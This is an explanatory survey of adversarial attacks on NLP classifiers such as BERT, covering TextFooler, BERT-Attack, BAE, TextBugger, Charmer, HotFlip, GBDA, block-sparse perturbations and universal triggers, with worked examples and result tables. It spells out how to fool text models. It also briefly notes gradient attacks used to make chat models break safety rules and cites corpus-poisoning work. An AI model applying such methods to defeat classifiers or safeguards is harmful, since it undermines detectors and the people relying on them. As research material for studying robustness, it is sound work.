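Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, survey these searches using a scheme that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2020 with TextAttack, a software library for attacking text models. It divides an attack into four parts:

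- The goal defines success, for example any wrong label or one particular label.
- The allowed changes are the edits available to the attacker. Most attacks replace words, but some insert, delete or reorder them, or edit single characters.
- The constraints rule out unacceptable results. An attack may require a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original, or limit the total number of edits.
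- The search method determines which edits the attack tries, and in what order.

Many published attacks differ in only one of these parts, so the scheme makes it easier to see what is new in each. It also helps in interpreting success rates, because loosening the constraints makes almost any attack more successful but produces worse texts.

### TextFooler

TextFooler, the black-box attack by Jin and colleagues, works as follows:

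1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability.
2. Rank the words by this score and drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the top word, look up the 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
4. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech. Put each remaining one into the text, and discard it if the text's overall meaning seems to change too much. The test for this is the cosine similarity between two vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network that represents a whole text as one vector.
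5. Query the model with each surviving version. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

Ordinary word vectors place "fast" close to "slow" because the two words occur in similar contexts. For step 3, TextFooler instead uses counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and merely related words further apart. Each word still has only one vector for all its senses, so a substitute can fit the wrong sense. In one failure reported by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money.

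TextFooler gets its importance scores entirely from the deletion queries in step 1 and computes no gradients, although Bouri and colleagues describe the scores as gradient-based.

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% with the ranking, and 80.8% on news articles, compared with 12.5%. The sentence-similarity check had a much smaller effect on success. Removing it lowered accuracy on IMDB reviews from 13.6% to 11.2% and reduced the number of queries by about a fifth. But some of the replacements were then bad, such as "diction" for "expressive" in a description of faces, where the attack with the check used "affective".

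### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.94 probability that this invented review is positive: "A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is clever." Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.71, deleting "clever" lowers it to 0.82, and no other deletion lowers it by more than 0.03. TextFooler would therefore start with "superb" and continue with "clever". The probabilities in the table are also invented.

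| Original word | Candidate | Result of the checks | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superbly | wrong part of speech | not queried |
| superb | gorgeous | sentence too different | not queried |
| superb | excellent | passes | 0.93 |
| superb | splendid | passes | 0.88 |
| superb | wondrous | passes | 0.66 |
| clever | trick | wrong part of speech | not queried |
| clever | ingenious | passes | 0.63 |
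| clever | smart | passes | 0.59 |
| clever | crafty | passes | 0.44 |

None of the replacements for "superb" flips the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous" and tries replacing another word. "Crafty" then brings the probability below one half. The final text is "A slow start, but the acting is wondrous and the ending is crafty", which the classifier labels negative. The attack used 20 queries: one for the original, 13 for the deletions and six for the candidates.

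This search is greedy, meaning it keeps the best option at each step and doesn't go back. It therefore never tried "splendid" together with "crafty", which might also have worked and reads a little better.

### The cost of searching

An attacker cannot try every combination of changes to a longer text. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 words to change in a 200-word review. If each word has 50 candidate replacements, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, ways to replace the chosen words, and so about 10⁶¹ variants in total.

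TextFooler needs at most about 1,200 queries for the same review: 200 to rank the words and 20 × 50 to test the candidates. This is close to the measured average of 1,134 on IMDB. Most of the reduction in queries compared with a simpler greedy search comes from the ranking. If the attack instead tested all candidates for all unchanged words before each change, it would need about 190,000 queries.

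TextFooler ranks words only once, on the original text, although each replacement can alter how much the other words matter. Beam search keeps several partly changed texts at once, so a poor early choice is less likely to ruin the result. Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered texts, favour those that do the most damage, and combine them, for example by taking each word at random from one of two parent texts. Roth and colleagues cite a comparison in which particle swarm optimisation, another population-based method, reliably found good solutions but needed many queries.

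### Candidates from a masked language model

A table of word vectors gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan use the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke". BERT was originally trained to predict hidden words from their context, so the pretrained model can propose words that fit the sentence, such as "terrible". Two attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack and BAE, use it this way.

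*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by replacing each one with BERT's mask token and measuring how far the correct label's logit falls. Its importance formula contains no attention weights, although some surveys say that it ranks words by attention. A 2019 attack by Hsieh and colleagues does use attention-based ranking, and Roth and colleagues list the two separately.

BERT-Attack finds replacements by running the pretrained BERT model once on the unmasked text and taking the most probable words at each position. Leaving the word visible keeps the proposals closer to its meaning. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Running the model once also saves time. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, the attack combines the proposals for each token and keeps the combinations that BERT rates most probable.

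A fluent substitution can still change the meaning. In the invented review above, "awful" fits "the acting is ___" as well as "superb" does. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack therefore uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler and an earlier genetic algorithm on BERT and IMDB. Clean accuracy was 90.9%.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries | Seconds per review |
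|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16.0 |

The genetic algorithm's accuracy figure comes from only 50 reviews, but the difference in the number of queries is too large to be due to chance in the sample. A larger target model helped little. BERT-Large's accuracy fell from 98.2% on clean text to 12.4% under BERT-Attack.

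The order in which the attack chose words seemed to matter less for BERT-Attack than for TextFooler. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, accuracy under BERT-Attack was 7.9% when it began with the most important words, 20.2% when it chose words at random and 27.2% when it began with the least important. But it also changed more words when it used the random and reverse orders, up to 15.0% instead of 8.8%. Jin and colleagues held that share fixed when they tested TextFooler, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

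BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, and then masks them. It can replace a word, insert a new one beside it, or do both. BERT generates 50 candidate words for each mask, and BAE discards those that lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. For replacements, it also checks that the new word has the same part of speech as the old one. The following accuracies are for BERT classifiers.

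| Attack | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| TextFooler | 32.0% | 27.0% |
| BAE, replacing only | 46.0% | 31.0% |
| BAE, inserting only | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| BAE, replacing or inserting | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| BAE, replacing and then inserting | 16.0% | 12.0% |

When it could only replace words, BAE was weaker than TextFooler on both datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the classifier started from the same weights as the model proposing the words, so these words barely change its internal representations. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack takes its candidates from the same source and did better than TextFooler in its authors' tests. BAE's advantage comes mainly from insertion, which leaves every original word in place. On a set of short film reviews, the attack failed on 24.3% of the sentences when it could only replace words but succeeded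 when it could also insert them.

The two sources of candidates also produce different English. TextFooler changed "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", while BAE changed it to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service".

### Typos and look-alike characters

An attacker can also misspell a word. A person who reads "fo0lish" still understands "foolish", but a tokenizer receives a different string. TextBugger, the attack by Li, Ji and colleagues, chooses among five edits for each important word:

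| Edit | Example for "foolish" |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
| Substitute a look-alike character or one from a nearby key | fo0lish |
| Replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours | silly |

The attack tries all five changes and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. To save queries on long texts, the black-box version first submits each sentence separately. It skips sentences that the model labels differently from the whole text and starts with the remaining sentence that the model classifies most confidently. Within a sentence, it ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's probability. The attack stops when the label flips, and gives up if the similarity to the original text falls below 0.8.

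In models that process whole words, a misspelling usually turns a known word into an unknown one. All unknown words share a single vector, so the model loses the word. BERT can nearly always break an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces, down to single letters. "Folish" might become "fol" and "ish". A classifier trained on reviews has seen the token "foolish" mostly in negative ones, but the pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so they are much weaker evidence of sentiment. Attention can sometimes recover the meaning from the pieces and the surrounding words, especially for common typos that were in the training data. Still, deleting one letter has replaced one token with two and moved every later token by one position, which is a large change to the model's input.

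Even a change in capitalisation can affect a model's output. In one example from Li, Ji and colleagues, changing "no" to "No" contributed to the model's error. They suspected that the model had separate vectors for the two forms.

Attackers can use look-alike characters to change the text a computer stores while keeping its appearance on screen similar. Roth and colleagues give two examples, writing "d" for "cl" and adding an accent to a letter. Depending on the font, the change can be almost impossible to notice or very obvious. Other alphabets contain letters that look the same as Latin ones, and some characters are invisible, so two texts that look identical can produce different tokens.

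In 2018, Li, Ji and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten online services and public models for sentiment analysis. It succeeded in 65.7% to 100% of cases on IMDB. These products have since changed, so the figures are weak evidence about the current versions, but they show that the attack worked without access to a model's weights.

### What happens to an undefended BERT

In 2026, Bouri and colleagues used TextAttack to run three of these attacks against an ordinary BERT classifier with no defence, on 1,000 randomly selected test examples per dataset. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

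| Attack | Candidates per word | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| TextFooler | 50 | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 50 | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| TextBugger | 8 | 5.3% | 10.9% |

The attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. TextBugger, which used at most eight candidates per word, was the strongest attack on IMDB but the weakest on QNLI.

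The settings let each attack change up to 40% of the tokens, or roughly 86 words in a 215-word review. The averages of 4% to 6% in the earlier experiments suggest that most reviews need far fewer changes. In one of Bouri and colleagues' illustrations, "enjoyed" becomes "liked", "movie" becomes "film" and several other words in a short review are replaced, which changes the prediction from 80% positive to 60% negative.

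### One or two characters

Character attacks had lost favour by the early 2020s, partly because researchers thought spelling correction would stop them. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) challenged this view with an attack called Charmer. Charmer limits the edit distance between the original text and the altered one, which is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. "Hello" is one edit from "Helo" and two from "Haloo".

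Charmer treats the gaps between characters as positions too, so a text of n characters has 2n + 1 places to edit. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Put a space at each position in turn, or remove the space if there is one already, and record the effect on the model's scores.
2. Keep the 20 positions where the effect was most damaging.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion.
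4. Keep the single edit that brings a wrong label closest to overtaking the correct one, and stop if it does overtake.

A text of 106 characters has 213 positions where an edit can be made. With an alphabet of 60 characters, testing every possible edit would take about 13,000 queries, while Charmer uses about 1,400 per edit. Charmer ranks the positions again after each edit, so unlike TextFooler it can account for how earlier changes affect later ones.

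The table compares attacks on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. The edit columns give the average number of character edits. The researchers used Llama 2-Chat 7B, a much larger language model, as a classifier and attacked it with a faster version of Charmer that tries only one position at a time.

| Attack | BERT, success | BERT, edits | Llama 2, success | Llama 2, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
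| BAE, replacing only | 66.4% | 10.1 | 60.1% | 10.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6% | 12.2 | 57.9% | 12.1 |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 41.9% | 9.0 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 85.8% | 20.9 |
| Charmer | 100.0% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 2.6 |

Across five datasets, Charmer succeeded against BERT in at least 97% of cases, with an average of 1.1 to 3.7 character edits. On SST-2, a single edit was enough for 64% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. Counting character edits favours an attack that edits characters, since replacing one word can take ten edits, but Charmer also had the highest success rate.

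Success rates for the older attacks appear to depend heavily on the settings. On the AG's News dataset, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a success rate of 29.9% for BERT-Attack against BERT. Li, Ma and colleagues had reported a fall in accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%, which is a success rate of about 89%. Differences in the implementation or constraints probably explain the gap, although neither paper tested this. Comparing success rates therefore requires knowing how each attack was configured, as well as its name.

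Constraints also explain why spelling defences had seemed so effective. Earlier tests allowed the attacker to change only lowercase English letters. The attacker also could not change the first or last letter of a word, edit a word shorter than four letters, or edit the same word twice. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded only 0.96% of the time against a defence that gives groups of similar words a shared encoding. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted just the restriction to lowercase letters, it succeeded 98.09% of the time. Against a trained typo corrector, Charmer succeeded 70.34% of the time under all the rules and 100% of the time without them.

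## Using gradients to choose tokens

The search attacks in the previous section send the model hundreds of altered texts to find which changes do damage. An attacker with the model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single backward pass, then run the model only on the most promising swaps.

### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this estimate. Suppose the token at some position has the embedding a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. A small shift δ changes the loss by about δ·g. Replacing the token with one whose embedding is b is a shift of b − a, so

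change in loss ≈ (b − a)·g

FGSM relies on the same linear approximation, but here the attacker can use only shifts that lead to real tokens.

In an invented example with three-dimensional embeddings, the gradient is g = (0.8, −0.5, 0.2) and the current token has the embedding a = (0.1, 0.3, 0). The two possible replacements have the embeddings b = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and c = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4).

| Replacement | Shift from a | Estimated change in loss |
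|---|---|---|
| b | (0.5, −0.5, 0.1) | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.67 |
| c | (0.1, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.08 − 0.30 + 0.08 = −0.14 |

The attacker wants to raise the loss, so they would try replacing the token with b. Replacing it with c would probably make the model more confident in the correct label.

With BERT, the attacker does this for all 30,000 vocabulary entries, which takes about 23 million multiplications per position. A text of 200 tokens takes 4.6 billion, well below the roughly 17 billion that BERT-Base needs to classify the text once. Testing all 6 million swaps directly would take 6 million runs of the model.

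Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the estimate from one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table selects the token's row. The gradient for token b's entry is therefore b·g, and subtracting the gradient for a's entry gives (b − a)·g again.

Their main experiments changed characters rather than words. They attacked a network with convolutional and recurrent layers that sorts AG's News articles into four topics. The attack kept the ten best partly altered texts at each step and recomputed the gradient after each change. By editing at most 10% of the characters, it made the network predict a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

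Word swaps worked far less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two swaps per film-review sentence and required each new word to have the same part of speech as the word it replaced and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those that a convolutional classifier had labelled correctly. The strict rules probably explain much of this, since using gradients to choose words can't succeed if no permitted word changes the label. Neither this classifier nor the earlier target was a Transformer.

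### Why the model must check the candidates

The estimate ignores how the gradient changes between a and b. The next term in the expansion accounts for this:

change in loss ≈ (b − a)·g + ½(b − a)ᵀH(b − a)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, b lies at a distance of about 0.71 from a. Suppose the loss curves downwards in that direction, with a second derivative of −3. The second term is then −½ × 3 × 0.51, or about −0.77, and the total change is −0.10. The swap that looked best would lower the loss.

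For a token in the same direction but a tenth as far away, the first term would be 0.067 and the second about −0.008, so the estimate would be nearly right. Real tokens are rarely that close together. Swapping several tokens at once adds another error, because each swap changes the gradient at the other positions.

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how well the gradient estimate ranks swaps in attacks on search models that represent passages as vectors. The swap it ranked first was the best only 9% of the time, but was among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but finding the best swap on that list requires testing each one on the model. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes shortlisting 50 tokens per position and testing each with the true loss.

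Another option is to consider only nearby tokens, where the linear approximation is better. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this to find glitch tokens, which language models fail to repeat when asked. By default, they search only the current token's 32 nearest neighbours. Larger neighbourhoods generally yielded fewer glitch tokens, which they attribute to the approximation getting worse with distance. But earlier work had found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, which might also explain why a local search does well.

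### GBDA: optimising probabilities

HotFlip moves from one real text to another. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) instead optimises a probability distribution over texts. Its method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), uses a matrix Θ with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to a row gives the probability of each token at that position.

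These probabilities can change gradually, but drawing a token from them is still an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient. GBDA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and turns them into a soft choice:

weight of token j = exp((Θⱼ + noiseⱼ)/T) / sum of the same expression over all tokens

Here Θⱼ is the token's score in one row. Suppose "film", "movie" and "picture" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the random noise added to them is 0.1, 1.5 and −0.2. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.2. At a temperature T of 1, the weights are 39%, 58% and 4%. At T = 0.1, "movie" gets 98%, which is nearly a definite choice. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so the probability that a token has the highest total equals the softmax probability computed from the original scores.

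The model then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Everything from Θ to the loss is now differentiable, so the attacker can use gradient descent to minimise

margin loss + λ₁ · (improbability of the text) + λ₂ · (loss of meaning)

The first term is the margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reaches zero when a wrong class beats the correct one by a chosen margin. The second term comes from a language model that predicts each token from the preceding ones, and it is high for odd or ungrammatical text. The third term is one minus the BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing context-dependent vectors for their tokens.

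The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Set the score of each original token to 12 or 15 and all other scores to 0. With BERT's vocabulary, the original token then starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%.
2. Draw ten soft texts, compute the combined loss and update Θ. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Draw real texts from the final distribution until one fools the model, up to a limit of 100.

Step 3 is necessary because the optimisation used blends of embeddings, so a real text drawn from the distribution may not fool the model. Guo and colleagues also converted each result to ordinary text and split it into tokens again before measuring accuracy, because this can change the tokens. For example, an attack might produce "juicy" from the tokens "jui" and "cy", while the tokenizer would split the same word into "juic" and "y".

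Guo and colleagues attacked three Transformers on 1,000 test inputs per task. GPT-2 is a language model that they fine-tuned for classification, and XLM is a multilingual model. DBPedia is a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic. Each cell shows accuracy on clean inputs, then accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
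| AG's News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

On MNLI, accuracy under attack ranged from 1.3% to 13.5%, depending on the model, the test set and which of the two sentences the attack changed. The attack took about 20 seconds per text, similar to BERT-Attack.

GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. Its matrix of scores is also very large for a method that usually changes only a few tokens. With BERT's vocabulary, a 200-token text needs 6 million scores.

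### Block-sparse perturbations

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, use far fewer numbers. They give each token a shift vector rᵢ in embedding space, which for BERT's dimensions means 768 numbers per token instead of 30,000. The attack minimises

−cross-entropy + α · (‖r₁‖ + ‖r₂‖ + … + ‖rₙ‖)

where ‖rᵢ‖ is the ordinary length of the shift. The second term favours block-sparse solutions, in which most of the shifts are exactly zero. Moving a token costs α per unit of distance, however short the move, so it pays only if the cross-entropy rises faster than that. If the penalty used squared lengths instead, tiny shifts would cost almost nothing, and the attack could spread small changes over every token.

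After each gradient step, the attack replaces each shifted embedding with the token in the vocabulary whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. This often gives back the original token, so the attack keeps a list of the texts it has already produced. If the new text is on the list, the attack discards the replacement and continues from the shifted embeddings, so that small steps can add up until another token becomes the closest. The attack starts with a high α to keep the number of changes low, and reduces α if it can't find an adversarial example.

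Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared their results with GBDA's on fine-tuned GPT-2 classifiers. Similarity is the cosine between sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Dataset | Block-sparse: accuracy | Block-sparse: similarity | GBDA: accuracy | GBDA: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 0.4% | 0.87 | 6.6% | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 1.8% | 0.87 | 2.9% | 0.94 |
| MNLI, first sentence changed | 3.0% | 0.85 | 2.8% | 0.82 |
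| MNLI, second sentence changed | 1.3% | 0.82 | 11.0% | 0.88 |

Accuracy was lower after the block-sparse attack than after GBDA in three of the four cases, but the block-sparse texts were also less similar to the originals in those cases. GBDA might have done as well with a weaker penalty on changes in meaning, so the table doesn't show which optimisation method is better.

In some published examples, the attack may also have changed the correct answer. In one MNLI example, GBDA changed "no" to "varying" in the claim that there is "no assigned value" for pesticide levels in water. This reversed the claim, and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. In another example, the first sentence says that a venue stages rock concerts, and the block-sparse attack changed "Most rock concerts take place" there to "Many rock concerts". The model's answer changed from neutral to entailment,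 and many readers would agree with the new answer. Low accuracy under attack is therefore partly due to texts on which the model's new answer is defensible.

### Transfer between text models

GBDA produces a distribution, so an attacker can draw many texts from it and try them on another model. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 samples per input to BERT, stopping when one fooled it. This requires only BERT's predicted labels, whereas TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack also need its scores. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

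| Dataset | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 12.6% (357) | 13.0% (419) |
| Yelp | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) | 12.0% (434) |
| IMDB | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) | 24.0% (592) |

The comparison is imperfect. On IMDB, the figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler are identical to those Li, Ma and colleagues had published for a BERT model with 90.9% clean accuracy. GBDA's target model had 93.0% clean accuracy, so the attacks may have been tested on different models. The query counts also exclude the optimisation of Θ on GPT-2.

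The same distributions fooled three other Transformers. On the news and review datasets, ALBERT's accuracy fell to 5.9–13.1% and RoBERTa's to 10.7–17.4%. XLNet's fell to 12.1% on IMDB. Weakening the penalty on changes in meaning improved transfer, so part of the transfer's strength comes from altering the text more.

These results contrast with the earlier finding by Jin and colleagues that IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT hardly affected a small convolutional network. There are several likely reasons. TextFooler stops as soon as the surrogate's label flips, so its examples may only just cross that model's decision boundary, while GBDA is designed to cross it by a margin. GBDA also allows up to 1,000 attempts per input, and the attacker can tell from the target's labels when one has worked. In GBDA's tests, the surrogate and the targets were all Transformers fine-tuned for the same task.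 An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data would probably do worse.

### Universal triggers

The attacks described so far build a new change for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen error when added to almost any input. Once someone finds such a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model or further computation.

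The search minimises the average loss for the target label over many inputs. It starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch, and averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch. It then uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements, for example 20 per position, and keeps those that give the lowest actual loss on the batch. Testing several candidates instead of using only the top-ranked one greatly improved the results. Keeping several partial triggers at once made little difference for classification.

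Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from their triggers for film-review sentences, since adding "awful" could change the correct answer. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered its accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive sentences falling from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

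For SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, they put a single word in front of the second sentence. They optimised the word on two models, ESIM and DA, and held back a third, DA-ELMo, to test whether the attack transferred.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
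| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

Of all the words in SNLI, "nobody" has the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label. Models trained on the dataset learn this shortcut whatever their architecture, which explains the near-perfect transfer on entailment pairs. An attacker can exploit the shortcut without gradients. When Wallace and colleagues took words straight from the association ranking, adding "no" cut DA's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.3%. Adding a word like "nobody" can also seem to change the sentence's meaning, so not every changed prediction is clearly an error.

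Contradictions were harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap.

None of these classifiers was a Transformer. The sentiment models and ESIM were recurrent networks, and DA uses attention to compare the words of two sentences but has no Transformer layers. The only clear Transformer in the study was GPT-2, which generated text instead of classifying it. The classification results therefore don't show how well one fixed trigger would work on BERT.

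Triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes" are also easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect them and describes a search for more sensible triggers for sentiment classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported triggers that were effective and natural to human readers.

### Gradient and search attacks in recent work

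Researchers have since used token gradients on generative language models, including to make chat models break their safety rules. Other uses are harmless or defensive. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) combines gradients with search to find texts that strongly activate a particular feature inside a model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes using HotFlip to alter a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from training on it.

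In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, published at a 2025 conference), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compared gradient and search attacks on much larger Transformers. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Each attack added a meaningless suffix to the input, such as an email that the model had to label as spam or not. The gradient attack optimised ten tokens separately for each input. A second attack, BEAST, searched for a 25-token suffix without using gradients, and a third tried random tokens.

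Howe and colleagues treat the gradient attack as stronger than BEAST. The difference may come partly from computation. BEAST tests about 1,200 candidates in total, while the gradient attack tests 128 in each round and ran for up to 128 rounds in some experiments. Each round of the random attack takes much less computation than one of the gradient attack, so Howe and colleagues ran the random attack for many more rounds.

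Larger models were not always harder to fool. On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

The white-box attack A2T-MLM uses gradients to decide which words to change and a masked language model to propose replacements. *WADBERT* (2026) reports that, among the attacks tested, a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests was least robust against A2T-MLM, while TextFooler had the lowest success rate. The tests did not check whether the altered requests would still work as web attacks, so some of the successes may be useless to an attacker.

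Search attacks still work when the weights are secret. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), TextFooler fooled a detector of machine-written text 72.3% of the time, using an average of 691 queries. A newer query-based attack from the same paper needed 63 queries per success. Charmer's results in the previous section show that search can also succeed almost every time without gradients if the rules allow enough kinds of edits.

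## What counts as a small change in text and in images

The rules about which changes a text attack may make affect both how often it succeeds and whether its successes are real errors. A changed input is an adversarial example only if the correct answer stays the same. For images, a tight limit on pixel changes nearly ensures this. Text has no comparable limit, and researchers disagree about how many published text attacks preserve the correct answer.

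| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values, which can change in very small steps | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| What a person notices | Often nothing, if values change by only a few grey levels | Every changed word is visible, but it may not seem odd |
| Correct label | Almost always survives a small ℓ∞ budget | Can change with a single word |
| Cost with the weights | One gradient covers every pixel value | One gradient gives a shortlist of swaps, which the attacker must then test |
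| Cost without the weights | Often thousands of queries | Tens to thousands of queries, depending on length |

For an attacker without the model's weights, one advantage of text is that it has few places to change. Deleting each word of a 215-word review in turn takes 215 queries, while testing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image separately would take 150,528. Black-box image attacks therefore change many pixels at once. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 60 queries for SNLI sentences of about eight words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

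Gradients also save time in attacks on text. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) timed attacks on older, non-Transformer classifiers. For reviews of up to 200 tokens, the gradient-based HotFlip took 0.6 seconds per review, while TextFooler took 8.0 seconds.

### Pixel limits and visibility

Suppose ε is four grey levels. The attacker can brighten one pixel by four levels and darken its neighbour by four, so the difference between them changes by at most eight. If a ladybug's shell and the leaf behind it differ by 60 levels in one colour channel, they still differ by at least 52 after the attack. Outlines and areas of colour remain visible, and people can still recognise the object.

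This holds only for small budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 would let the attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the object. It also fails if the label depends on very faint detail, as it might in some medical scans.

Even at small budgets, the ℓ∞ norm only roughly measures how visible a change is. Adding four levels to every pixel makes a photograph slightly brighter, which few viewers would notice. Broad stripes of +4 and −4 across a clear sky have the same norm but are easier to see. Turning one black pixel white gives the largest possible norm, yet it may look like a speck of dust. Researchers use the norm because it is easy to compute and because a change with a small norm leaves the image's correct label unchanged.

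### One edit can reverse the meaning of a text

If an image perturbation might change the correct label, the attacker can reduce ε. The smallest possible edit to a text is one character, and even that can reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not" in "It is now safe to swim". Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "the food was good", where BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad". This counts as one word edit, as does changing "film" to "movie", which keeps the meaning.

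Xu and colleagues set four requirements for a good adversarial text: it should fool the model, resemble the original, read naturally and keep the original label. They argue that for images, the last two normally follow from the second. A sentence, however, can closely resemble the original and still have the opposite sentiment.

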